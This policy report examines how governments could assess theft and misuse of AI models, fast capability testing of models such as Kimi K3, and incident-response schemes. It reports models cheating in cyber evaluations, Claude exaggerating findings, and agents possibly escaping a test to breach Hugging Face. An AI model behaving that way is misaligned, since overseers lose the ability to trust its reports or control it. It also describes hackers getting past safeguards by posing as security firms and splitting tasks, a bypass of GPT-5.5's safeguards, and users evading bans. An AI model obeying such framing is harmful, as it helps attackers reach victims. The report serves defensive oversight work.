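A short lag before public models catch up is a poor reason to delay a warning. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before everyone can get the same capabilities, and a theft takes that time away. If the advantage lasts only four months, most of the extra danger falls within those months, so a warning is most useful in the first few days. The short lag is more relevant when officials decide how long to keep expensive measures in place. They could set a review for the date when they expect public models to catch up, although hospitals would then need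 the same defences against anyone who downloads one of those models.

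## How would it assess misuse that is still going on?

When someone misuses a model on a developer's own servers, the developer can usually see which accounts are involved and what they asked for, so an assessor starts with better evidence than if the model had been stolen. The developer can also cut off access, but this alerts the user that somebody has noticed. The user can then open a new account or switch to another company's model.

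The developer's information is also incomplete. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will keep none of their prompts, and resellers send requests from many people through one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from paying customers, so the account details would have led police to victims of the theft.

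An assessor needs to answer six questions, roughly in this order:

1. Is the misuse continuing?
2. Who are the targets, and how many are there?
3. What did the model add that the user lacked?
4. Would another available model serve the user as well?
5. Would cutting access reduce the harm, or mainly alert the user?
6. Are similar users active elsewhere?

Officials can often partly answer the first two questions from the developer's records within a day. Working out what the model added can take months, so they shouldn't wait for that to warn the targets.

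### A spying campaign in September 2025

The fullest public timeline of this kind of misuse is of a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and split the job into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

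| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Up to two weeks before detection | The first hacking that Anthropic could later confirm |
| Mid-September 2025 | An automated alert leads staff to investigate |
| The next ten days | Anthropic bans accounts as it finds them, notifies affected organisations and works with the authorities |
| 13 November | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 14 November | Anthropic corrects an error about the speed of the attack |
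| 26 November | A committee of the US House of Representatives asks Anthropic's chief executive to testify |
| 17 December | The head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team testifies |

Anthropic could stop the hackers from using the accounts it had found, but that didn't necessarily end the break-ins. It found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' systems to other teams. An assessor should therefore ask separately whether the user still has access to the model and whether the user is still inside anyone's network, though the developer can answer only the first question.

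The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but got into only a handful. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that they had breached at least 30, which would have made the campaign look several times more successful than it was. A count of targets can also understate the number of victims. In a 2026 case, criminals broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

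The public summary also misstated the peak rate as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The correction came two months after detection, when the company had had plenty of time to check. Officials should expect more errors like this in a first phone call.

More seriously, outside experts complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let others check whether the same group has attacked them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the report contained nothing that defenders could act on. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) pointed out that other organisations couldn't tell whether they were victims too.

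Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements. This helps those organisations, but a hospital without an agreement would have had no indicators to check its systems against. A government could send them to hospitals through its cyber security agency without telling the attackers exactly what investigators know.

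Outsiders couldn't fully check who was responsible. Anthropic based its high-confidence attribution on the group's infrastructure, targets and working hours, which matched the Chinese working day and holidays. Klein said there was more evidence he couldn't disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that they wanted people to notice. An institute should ask to see the undisclosed evidence before it repeats a developer's "high confidence" to a minister.

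A Russian espionage case in Anthropic's 2026 report is better corroborated by outside sources. Anthropic found more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and its attribution matched other public reporting. Microsoft had also described one of the group's methods in July. But Anthropic's account doesn't give the dates of detection or notification, so the 2025 campaign remains the better guide to timing.

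### What did the model add?

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the 2025 campaign. At the December hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham of Anthropic gave a preliminary estimate that one human operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team.

Those figures measure how much work the model did, but not how much more the hackers could do because of it. Ordinary hacking software also automates a lot of work. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. Klein said the hardest part was building the system that directed Claude, and people did that. Claude also invented passwords and exaggerated its findings, so the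 operators had to check its results.

Graham told Congress that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques. The model probably let a skilled group attack more targets at once, rather than giving it new abilities. But a model could give new abilities to less skilled users. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a lone hacktivist and several criminals who ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Such cases also make it harder to guess who is responsible, because a sophisticated attack no longer suggests that a state is behind it.

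To decide whether to cut access, officials need to compare the model with whatever the user would switch to. Suppose a group could attack 30 organisations in a month with its current model, 24 with an open-weight model and five without AI. The current model adds 25 targets compared with no AI, but suspending it would spare only six if the group switched to the open-weight model. An official who heard only that the model added 25 targets would expect far too much from a suspension.

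### Cutting off a user who can come back

In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Some of these scientists had links to military institutions.

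Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' location, and told governments and other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through accounts opened under new identities, and it changed the service to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, while the research on the virus continued.

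The ban slowed the platform and may have denied its users the strongest model for some of their questions. But it moved those questions to companies that might not be looking for them. Misuse can also move within one company. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to Alibaba's copying of Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts.

Sometimes it makes sense to watch a user before cutting them off, because investigators may find other accounts, victims or accomplices. How long they can safely watch depends on how fast the harm is growing. In one 2026 break-in, criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so waiting even an afternoon would have been a mistake. A research project that will take months leaves more time, and a day of observation might reveal who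 is paying for it. If investigators wait, the developer can still block the most dangerous answers, although repeated refusals may make the user suspicious.

Before closing the accounts, the developer should save its records and try to find all the linked accounts so it can close them together. In 2025, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them. That limited the harm from each one but could have warned the hackers while they still had others.

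An institute is well placed to find out whether similar users are active elsewhere, because it can ask several developers the same question. Each company sees only its own service, so a user who splits work among three companies' models may look harmless to each of them. Coordination is also useful because there are many cases. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. By September 2026, it had found the methods of the 2025 spying campaign among every class of attacker it investigated.

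### When the user may want a biological weapon

Suspected help with a biological weapon is the hardest kind of misuse to assess. Unlike a hacking campaign, which leaves traces in its victims' systems, a weapons project may have no victims until it succeeds. Intent may also be hard to infer from the prompts, because the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

Someone who openly asks for a weapon is likely to be unsophisticated. Skilled users can describe their work as medicine, and some may not know they are helping to build a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

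Anthropic described five biological cases in its 2026 report, including the chikungunya platform, but did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Claude's contribution varied widely. A bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with older, weaker models, and Anthropic judged that the models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study planning. In another case, a newer model took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Doing the experiments would still require much more than a written application.

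The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Of these participants, 77 had the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 had only the internet.

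Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. An assessor could easily mistake this result for proof that AI doesn't help.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI did better in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. If 20% of novices would complete a task without AI, that means about 28% would complete it with AI, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%.

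These are averages for novices, but an assessor has to judge one user. In the trial, people who used AI more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, the task that most often succeeded, so a long chat history is weak evidence that a user has gained much. A trained virologist might gain more than a novice because they could spot the model's mistakes, or less because they already knew the answers. The trial also supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

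The results are an even weaker guide to newer models. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says that tests of Opus 4 and similar models clearly showed they couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but it no longer gives that assurance about its current models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. An assessor could cite the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models gave the average novice limited help, but should have low confidence about how much a 2026 model helped a particular user.

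### How one missing record changes the odds

Suppose a developer reports an account that has asked for help planning research on a dangerous virus. The user claims to work at a university. Assessors consider whether the user is a genuine researcher or an impostor who wants a weapon.

They start with a 2% chance that the user is an impostor. Findings from Anthropic give some support for a low starting figure. It checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The exact figure can't be derived from these findings, because Anthropic didn't establish what the researchers intended and didn't check other users.

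The university then tells the assessors that it has no record of the user. They estimate that this would happen with 50% of impostors, since the rest would borrow a real researcher's name, and with 1% of genuine researchers, such as recent arrivals. Bayes' rule compares how often each explanation would produce the new fact:

(0.02 × 0.50) ÷ (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0100 ÷ 0.0198 ≈ 51%

Out of 1,000 such users, 20 are impostors and 980 are genuine. The university has no record of ten of the impostors and about ten of the genuine users, so about half the people without a record are impostors.

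One phone call has raised the probability from 2% to about 51%, but the answer depends heavily on the assessors' guesses:

| Starting chance of an impostor | Genuine researchers with no record | Chance of an impostor after the call |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 51% |
| 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 9% |

The assessors should therefore report a range of about 9 to 51% with low confidence. They should also ask the university how often its records leave out visitors and new staff, because the answer could cut the estimate by two-thirds.

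A fact that sounds more suspicious can matter much less. Suppose the assessors had learned that the user was hiding their location. If 80% of impostors and 40% of genuine researchers in this group hide theirs, the probability that the user is an impostor rises only from 2% to about 4%. The 40% is invented too, but all five of Anthropic's cases involved people getting around its regional restrictions, and the company identified them as working scientists.

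The two explanations also leave out the possibility of a real researcher who works on a state weapons programme. That person would appear in the university's records, so finding the name there shouldn't end the investigation.

### When another agency should take over

An institute should bring in another agency as soon as that agency can get evidence or take action that the institute can't. In the university example, the police could find out who is behind the account and seek a warrant to search their home or laboratory. If the user may be working for a foreign state, intelligence agencies may already know about the programme. Health and biosecurity officials can check whether the laboratory exists, what it is allowed to hold and whether anyone nearby has an unexplained illness. In a hacking case, the institute should tell the cyber security agency about the targets at once, even if nobody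 knows who the attackers are.

None of this requires proof of a crime. A 9% chance that someone wants a biological weapon is probably enough to call the police, though officials should agree on the exact threshold before an incident. But even at 51%, about half the people reported would be genuine researchers, and an investigation could ruin their careers. The institute should give the police the probability along with the name, and only the messages they need.

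After the police take over, the institute can still assess evidence for them and update its risk level as they learn more. For example, investigators may find a list of questions on a suspect's computer and need to know whether the model's answers were correct, whether they went beyond a textbook and whether another model would have given them.

If police want an account left open while they gather evidence and the developer wants to close it immediately, someone needs the authority to decide. At the December 2025 hearing, a congressman asked how much the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see when hackers misused AI tools, and Graham didn't know. Another congressman, Morgan Luttrell, asked which department companies worked with to secure communications networks. He had found that departments tended to pass the matter along, and he couldn't find anybody "running point".

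## How fast can government institutes test a model?

If nobody has tested a stolen or misused model before an incident, assessors need results quickly. The best public example of fast testing is from July 2026, when AISI and CAISI published results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seven days after its release.

### Kimi K3 in a week

Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Governments therefore had four days to prepare before the weights were due, after which anyone could download them and the release could not be reversed.

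One of the two tests the institutes ran, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. As CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. A criminal might do something similar with a newly published security update, studying the fix and then attacking computers that haven't installed it.

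The second test was The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (earlier open-weight model) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
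| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if someone gave it a way in. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The American models ran with their filters switched off, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

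Reaching step 17 doesn't mean that K3 did half the work. According to TechInformed, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

### What 41 tasks and ten attempts can show

K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, but its true success rate could be well above or below 10%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If a criminal group used K3 against 20 networks like the simulated one, the chance of succeeding against at least one would be about 6% at a success rate of 0.3% and 88% at a rate of 10%. At 45%, it would be almost certain.

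A single success still proves that K3 can take over a target, which is often what an official most needs to know on the first day. Failures are weaker evidence that it can't, because even if K3 fails all 41 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0 to about 9%. A model that succeeded 5% of the time would fail all 41 tasks in about one of every eight tests, yet an attacker who used it on 100 flaws could expect five successes.

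These intervals also assume that the tasks are a fair sample of what an attacker would face. All 41 flaws are in one piece of software, so even the 9% limit applies only to flaws like these and can't be used to estimate the risk to, for example, a hospital's patient records.

The samples are large enough to support the main comparison on ExploitBench. If a leading American model succeeded on 20 of 41 tasks, its interval would run from about 33% to 65%, far above K3's. The ten attempts at the network attack are weaker evidence. If K3 were as reliable as the model that succeeded six times, a gap this wide would still appear by chance about 6% of the time. Nobody could distinguish K3 from GPT-5.5 by complete attacks alone, since GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts that spring, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

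More attempts would narrow the interval fairly cheaply. A run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. If ten of them succeeded, the interval would shrink to between 5% and 18%. The runs can go in parallel, so with enough hardware, 100 need not take much longer than ten.

### An overall score from one benchmark

CAISI combines a model's results into one overall score with a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates how able each model is and how hard each task is. The chance of success depends on the difference between the two:

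chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On the published scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of success. If one model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points above it has a 91% chance (odds of 10 to 1).

K3's cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores drew on several benchmarks. The institutes said they ran a "selective set" of tests because of how K3 was hosted. They didn't elaborate, but the weights weren't public yet, so they couldn't download K3 and run it on their own servers as CAISI had done with GLM-5.2.

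The institutes gave K3's score a wider margin of error than the others. It probably still understates the uncertainty, because the method assumes that a single ability explains performance on every task. A model can be good at one kind of hacking and worse at another, so a ranking based on one test can be overconfident. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, Claude Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57% to 41%, but GPT-5.5 won on a set of hacking puzzles by 71% to 66%.

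Small score differences on the same benchmark also need careful interpretation. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the K3 assessment. That three-point difference isn't trivial compared with K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2.

### Did the test underrate K3?

Testers can underestimate an unfamiliar model because they haven't learned how to get its best performance. Some critics of the K3 assessment argued that the model uses many tokens and may have run out of them before showing everything it could do. An attacker with a downloaded copy could spend months finding better prompts and let the model run for as long as it needed.

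AISI accepts part of this argument. In its earlier study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, AISI said its set-up probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it hadn't adjusted its methods for them. AISI also said it couldn't tell whether a model that stalled partway through a simulated attack lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. An attacker could probably fix the second problem more easily, for example by giving the model software that keeps notes.

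Several AISI studies listed in *Updates on AISI's work* found that larger token limits raise measured capability. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* adds that testing with a fixed limit can understate the capability of newer models in particular.

Small changes to a prompt can affect a model's test results. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model's scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt recommended by its developer, Z.ai. The prompt only specified how to format the answer. The effect could be larger or smaller in a hacking task with hundreds of steps.

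Later evidence supports the ranking but doesn't settle how much the institutes underestimated K3. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular tested a copy of K3 that it ran itself. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack challenges, which no publicly tested model could do at the end of 2025. It solved nothing in a harder set that uses real targets, and the best closed models remained clearly ahead. K3 therefore ranked above GLM-5.2 and below the leading models, as it had in July.

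To measure the underestimate, someone would have to repeat the July tests with better prompts and more tokens. AISI had said it would test K3 again once the weights were public. The institutes updated their assessment on 12 August, but K3's overall score still depended on ExploitBench alone. AISI's list of publications included no new K3 test as of late November, and NIST's included none as of early December.

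K3's training may also explain its weak hacking scores. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve K3. The Decoder suggests that, if so, K3 would have seen few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block them. The scores are consistent with both this explanation and under-elicitation by the testers.

### "Well behind" or "near-frontier"

The institutes called their assessment preliminary and explained its limits, but other people's summaries left out much of this. Shen (2026) was headlined *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the article noted that the institutes hadn't named the American models. A later newsletter item, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, used the K3 result to suggest that alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat.

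In November, a report from the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said that American companies were adopting Chinese models partly because of their "near-frontier performance". It warned that the risks were growing and that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in how these models behave.

Both descriptions can be true, since a model can be close to the best at office work and well behind at building browser attacks. But a minister who heard only "well behind" might not learn that K3 had completed a simulated attack on a company. An institute could put both findings in its first sentence: "K3 is much weaker at hacking than the best American models, but it can sometimes break into a poorly defended network without help."

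### Prepared tests and cold starts

CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro about as quickly as the two institutes assessed K3, and it covered nine benchmarks because it could download the weights. Its assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 took at least three weeks. In most of these cases, the testers had no special access before the release. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have given government testers versions of their models with the filters switched off.

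| Model | Start | Time from release to results | What the testers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | Cold | 36 days | Eight benchmarks, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cold | About a week | Nine benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | Cold | 22 days to finish the assessment | Nine benchmarks, safeguards, resistance to hijacking |
| Kimi K3 | Apparently cold | 7 days | Two cyber tests, safeguards |
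| Claude Mythos Preview | With the developer's help | Under three weeks | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks |
| GPT-5.5 | With the developer's help | By early May, after an April release | Cyber tasks, simulated attacks, safeguards |

The last two times aren't directly comparable with the others. Testers who have an agreement with a developer can start before the release, so the public dates don't show how long the work took. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 8 July, but the text includes a stock market value from 17 July, so the public version appeared at least 31 days after the model's release.

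An institute starting from scratch needs time to set up a model before the first test. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights, put them on its own rented servers and chose the compressed version that Z.ai seemed to use. It then repeated two of the tests Z.ai had published, to make sure a wrong setting wasn't lowering the scores. CAISI did a similar check on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and saved time by running only part of one cyber benchmark and estimating the rest.

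Help from the developer removes much of this work, but not all of it. AISI found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

For open-weight models, the most important deadline is the day the weights come out. Moonshot left 11 days before releasing K3's weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested it. In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and again promised the weights within 11 days, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training. A week is enough to check whether the model is worse at hacking than K3, but probably not to find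 out whether further training could restore the missing skills, which outsiders can't easily try until they have the weights.

### What could exist in a day, a week or a month

The fastest cold tests in the table took about a week, so a 24-hour test of an unfamiliar model would be new. The following times are therefore partly guesses:

| Time | If the institute has access and working tests | If it starts cold |
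|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Results from earlier tests, a check of the safeguards, perhaps a first run of one benchmark | The developer's own scores, results for the previous model |
| A week | Several benchmarks, dozens of simulated attacks, some improvement of prompts | Roughly what the institutes published on K3, or several benchmarks if the weights are public |
| A month | A broad assessment with better elicitation | Roughly what CAISI published on GLM-5.2 |
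| Later | The most that a determined attacker could get from the model | The same |

Officials should treat the first day's evidence with care. V4 Pro is about two months behind the leading American models by DeepSeek's own figures, but about eight months behind by CAISI's tests, some of which aren't public. Quick checks of safeguards can also mislead. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step.

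A model stolen from a cooperative developer could be easier to assess than an unfamiliar model that has been released. The developer already has a working copy and knows which prompts work well with it, so an institute might start testing within hours. Some questions would still take months to answer. In the trial that Hong and colleagues ran with laboratory beginners, the experiments alone took eight weeks.

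AI agents could shorten several of these steps. They can set up servers, adapt test software and try hundreds of prompts overnight. CAISI already uses an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. Agents could also help read the records of each run. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may need checking before anyone reports it to a minister.

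Better statistics can also save time. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch) describes an AISI tool that stops testing a task once the estimate is precise enough. The tool removed between 57% and 97% of trials without changing the overall conclusions. A typical evaluation with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each would therefore need between 60 and 860 trials instead of 2,000. The tool stops less readily with weak models, where a rare success matters most, so it might have saved less time on a result like K3's 0 in 41.

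Nobody has published a measurement of how much faster agents make a whole government evaluation. If access and tests are ready, agents might cut a week's work to two or three days, mostly by speeding up preparation and review. Institutes would need to keep the agents isolated, since AISI's incident in July began with test agents that had open internet access. Agents also can't test a model that the institute can't run. The way K3 was hosted limited the July assessment, and extra agents probably wouldn't have helped much with this limit before Moonshot published the weights.

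## What capability could a government realistically build?

Governments already have testers, crisis centres and emergency plans that they could use in an AI incident. Few seem to have an agreed way to turn a developer's first phone call into a graded risk assessment that a minister can use the same day. A small duty team inside an existing AI institute would probably be the cheapest way to provide this.

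### What governments have now

Britain has people who can test AI models, but it is still writing its plan for incidents involving AI agents. Narayan's October 2026 statement to Parliament does not mention a duty rota or a deadline for a first assessment. It confirms that the AI Security Institute still gets access to the most powerful models before release, so the institute would probably know something about a new model if someone stole it.

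The United States has more government bodies involved and divides the work between them less clearly. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, Raul Brens Jr. writes that a coordinated federal response came roughly two months after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. The government was responding to a new model rather than an incident, so the delay doesn't show how fast officials would react to a theft. But it suggests that agencies had no plan ready for a sudden jump in hacking capability.

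In July, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished its voluntary framework for testing models in August but didn't publish it.

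CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is weaker than it was in the summer. An Associated Press story in November reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That makes it harder to keep the assessor separate from the decision-maker.

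China has the most formal plans. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from a national standards committee sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out steps for prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. These guidelines are mainly for companies, and Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules deal more with harmful content and ordinary security than with catastrophes.

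The EU also leaves much of the planning to developers. Those that sign its Code of Practice must estimate when their models might reach a higher tier of risk, so that authorities can prepare.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. The review used public information, so it would have missed any secret plans.

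### What officials lacked in exercises

In a 2025 RAND study of loss-of-control emergencies, Somani and colleagues found that detection depended mostly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. They warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommended that developers write rules for when to escalate an alarm and practise using them.

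Exercises give some idea of what officials would need from an assessment. The first US exercise, in June 2024, brought together more than 50 experts for four hours, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants explored how government and companies could share information about threats, but the organisers kept the scenario secret. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* now includes two such exercises.

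RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which participants played the US president's national security advisers. They had to respond to a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. One week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

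The participants wanted to deter China from further moves, for example around Taiwan, if it was responsible, but they wanted its help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. Because these responses were incompatible, they asked for a way to attribute an attack quickly. An institute shouldn't promise quick attribution, since it took a week to link the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI. But the participants also found steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might control. Assessors could include those steps in their first notice.

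RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila ran three more exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed the model's developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake. Halfway through, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the ministers lost most of the influence they had over the first one.

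*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They couldn't judge the model's risks without the developer's account, and they didn't know which critical systems were most exposed.

Other exercises have used different threats. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report in the same RAND series, describes ten sessions with 119 participants on an AI-generated virus that escaped by accident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, which is closer to what a duty officer might see.

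These exercises are better evidence of what people ask for than of what would help them. In the four sessions that Smith and colleagues ran, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts, not current or former officials. None of the published results shows whether a graded assessment leads to better decisions. A government could test that fairly cheaply by giving half the groups a graded assessment and the other half the raw reports.

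### What to deliver at 3, 24 and 72 hours

The scheme in this table is a proposal that no government appears to use. The quick first grade and the separate confidence levels come from outbreak agencies, and the one-week deadline comes from the Kimi K3 assessment. The other deadlines, the staff numbers and the limits on claims are suggestions.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | One week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
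| Product | One-page notice | Graded assessment of about three pages | Tested update of about three pages | Technical report with a two-page summary |
| Contents | What happened, whether it is continuing, provisional risk level, time of next update | Likelihood and consequences with a confidence level for each, competing explanations | What has changed, new test results, risk with and without action | Timeline, methods, margins of error, disagreements |
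| Staff | 2 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Evidence required | A call with the developer or victim, the institute's file on the model | Extracts from logs, earlier test results, a second source | Logs that institute staff have checked, at least one new test | Full logs, repeated tests, comments from outside reviewers |
| Must not claim | Who is responsible, or that the incident is over everywhere | That the model lacks an ability nobody has tested | That a few failed attempts show the model is safe | That the tests found the most an attacker could achieve |

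The two people on duty would be an assessor and an engineer who knows the models. A cyber security specialist, an expert on the sector at risk, an intelligence officer, a statistician and an editor would join them for the 24-hour assessment. An eighth person, who took no part in the drafting, would check for mistakes such as a miscopied rating. Four testers would join for the 72-hour update, and three more people for the full report.

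If the institute had learned of the Hugging Face breach on 16 July, its first notice might have read:

> We assess, with low confidence, that there is a high risk of the same agent breaking into other companies over the next seven days. Hugging Face has removed the intruder from its own systems, but nobody has found the source, so the agent may still be running. Someone may be misusing a hosted or open-weight model, or a model may have escaped from a test. We are asking the main developers to check their agents' outgoing traffic and will report their answers by 18:00.

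Nobody publicly suggested an escaped test at the time, so the example benefits from hindsight. But a duty officer working from a standard list of possible explanations, covering theft, misuse and models acting outside their instructions, would have included that possibility. The officer's question to developers would have reached OpenAI three days before its own monitoring led staff to the problem. OpenAI might still have missed the problem, but its staff would have had a reason to recheck their earlier alerts.

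A draft scheme posted for criticism on an online forum divides the same 72 hours differently. In the first six hours, the developer preserves its logs and keeps observations separate from explanations. By the end of the first day, it writes a preliminary report, and an independent evaluator checks the evidence. Officials weigh their options on the second day, and the public gets more information on the third.

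The draft scheme's first step is worth copying, because a developer that restarts its servers in a hurry can destroy evidence. The later steps are too slow for some incidents, even though they are meant as changes of emphasis rather than strict phases. The agents at Hugging Face took over several clusters in less than 13 hours, so officials need an initial assessment on the first afternoon, even if it supports only cautious measures.

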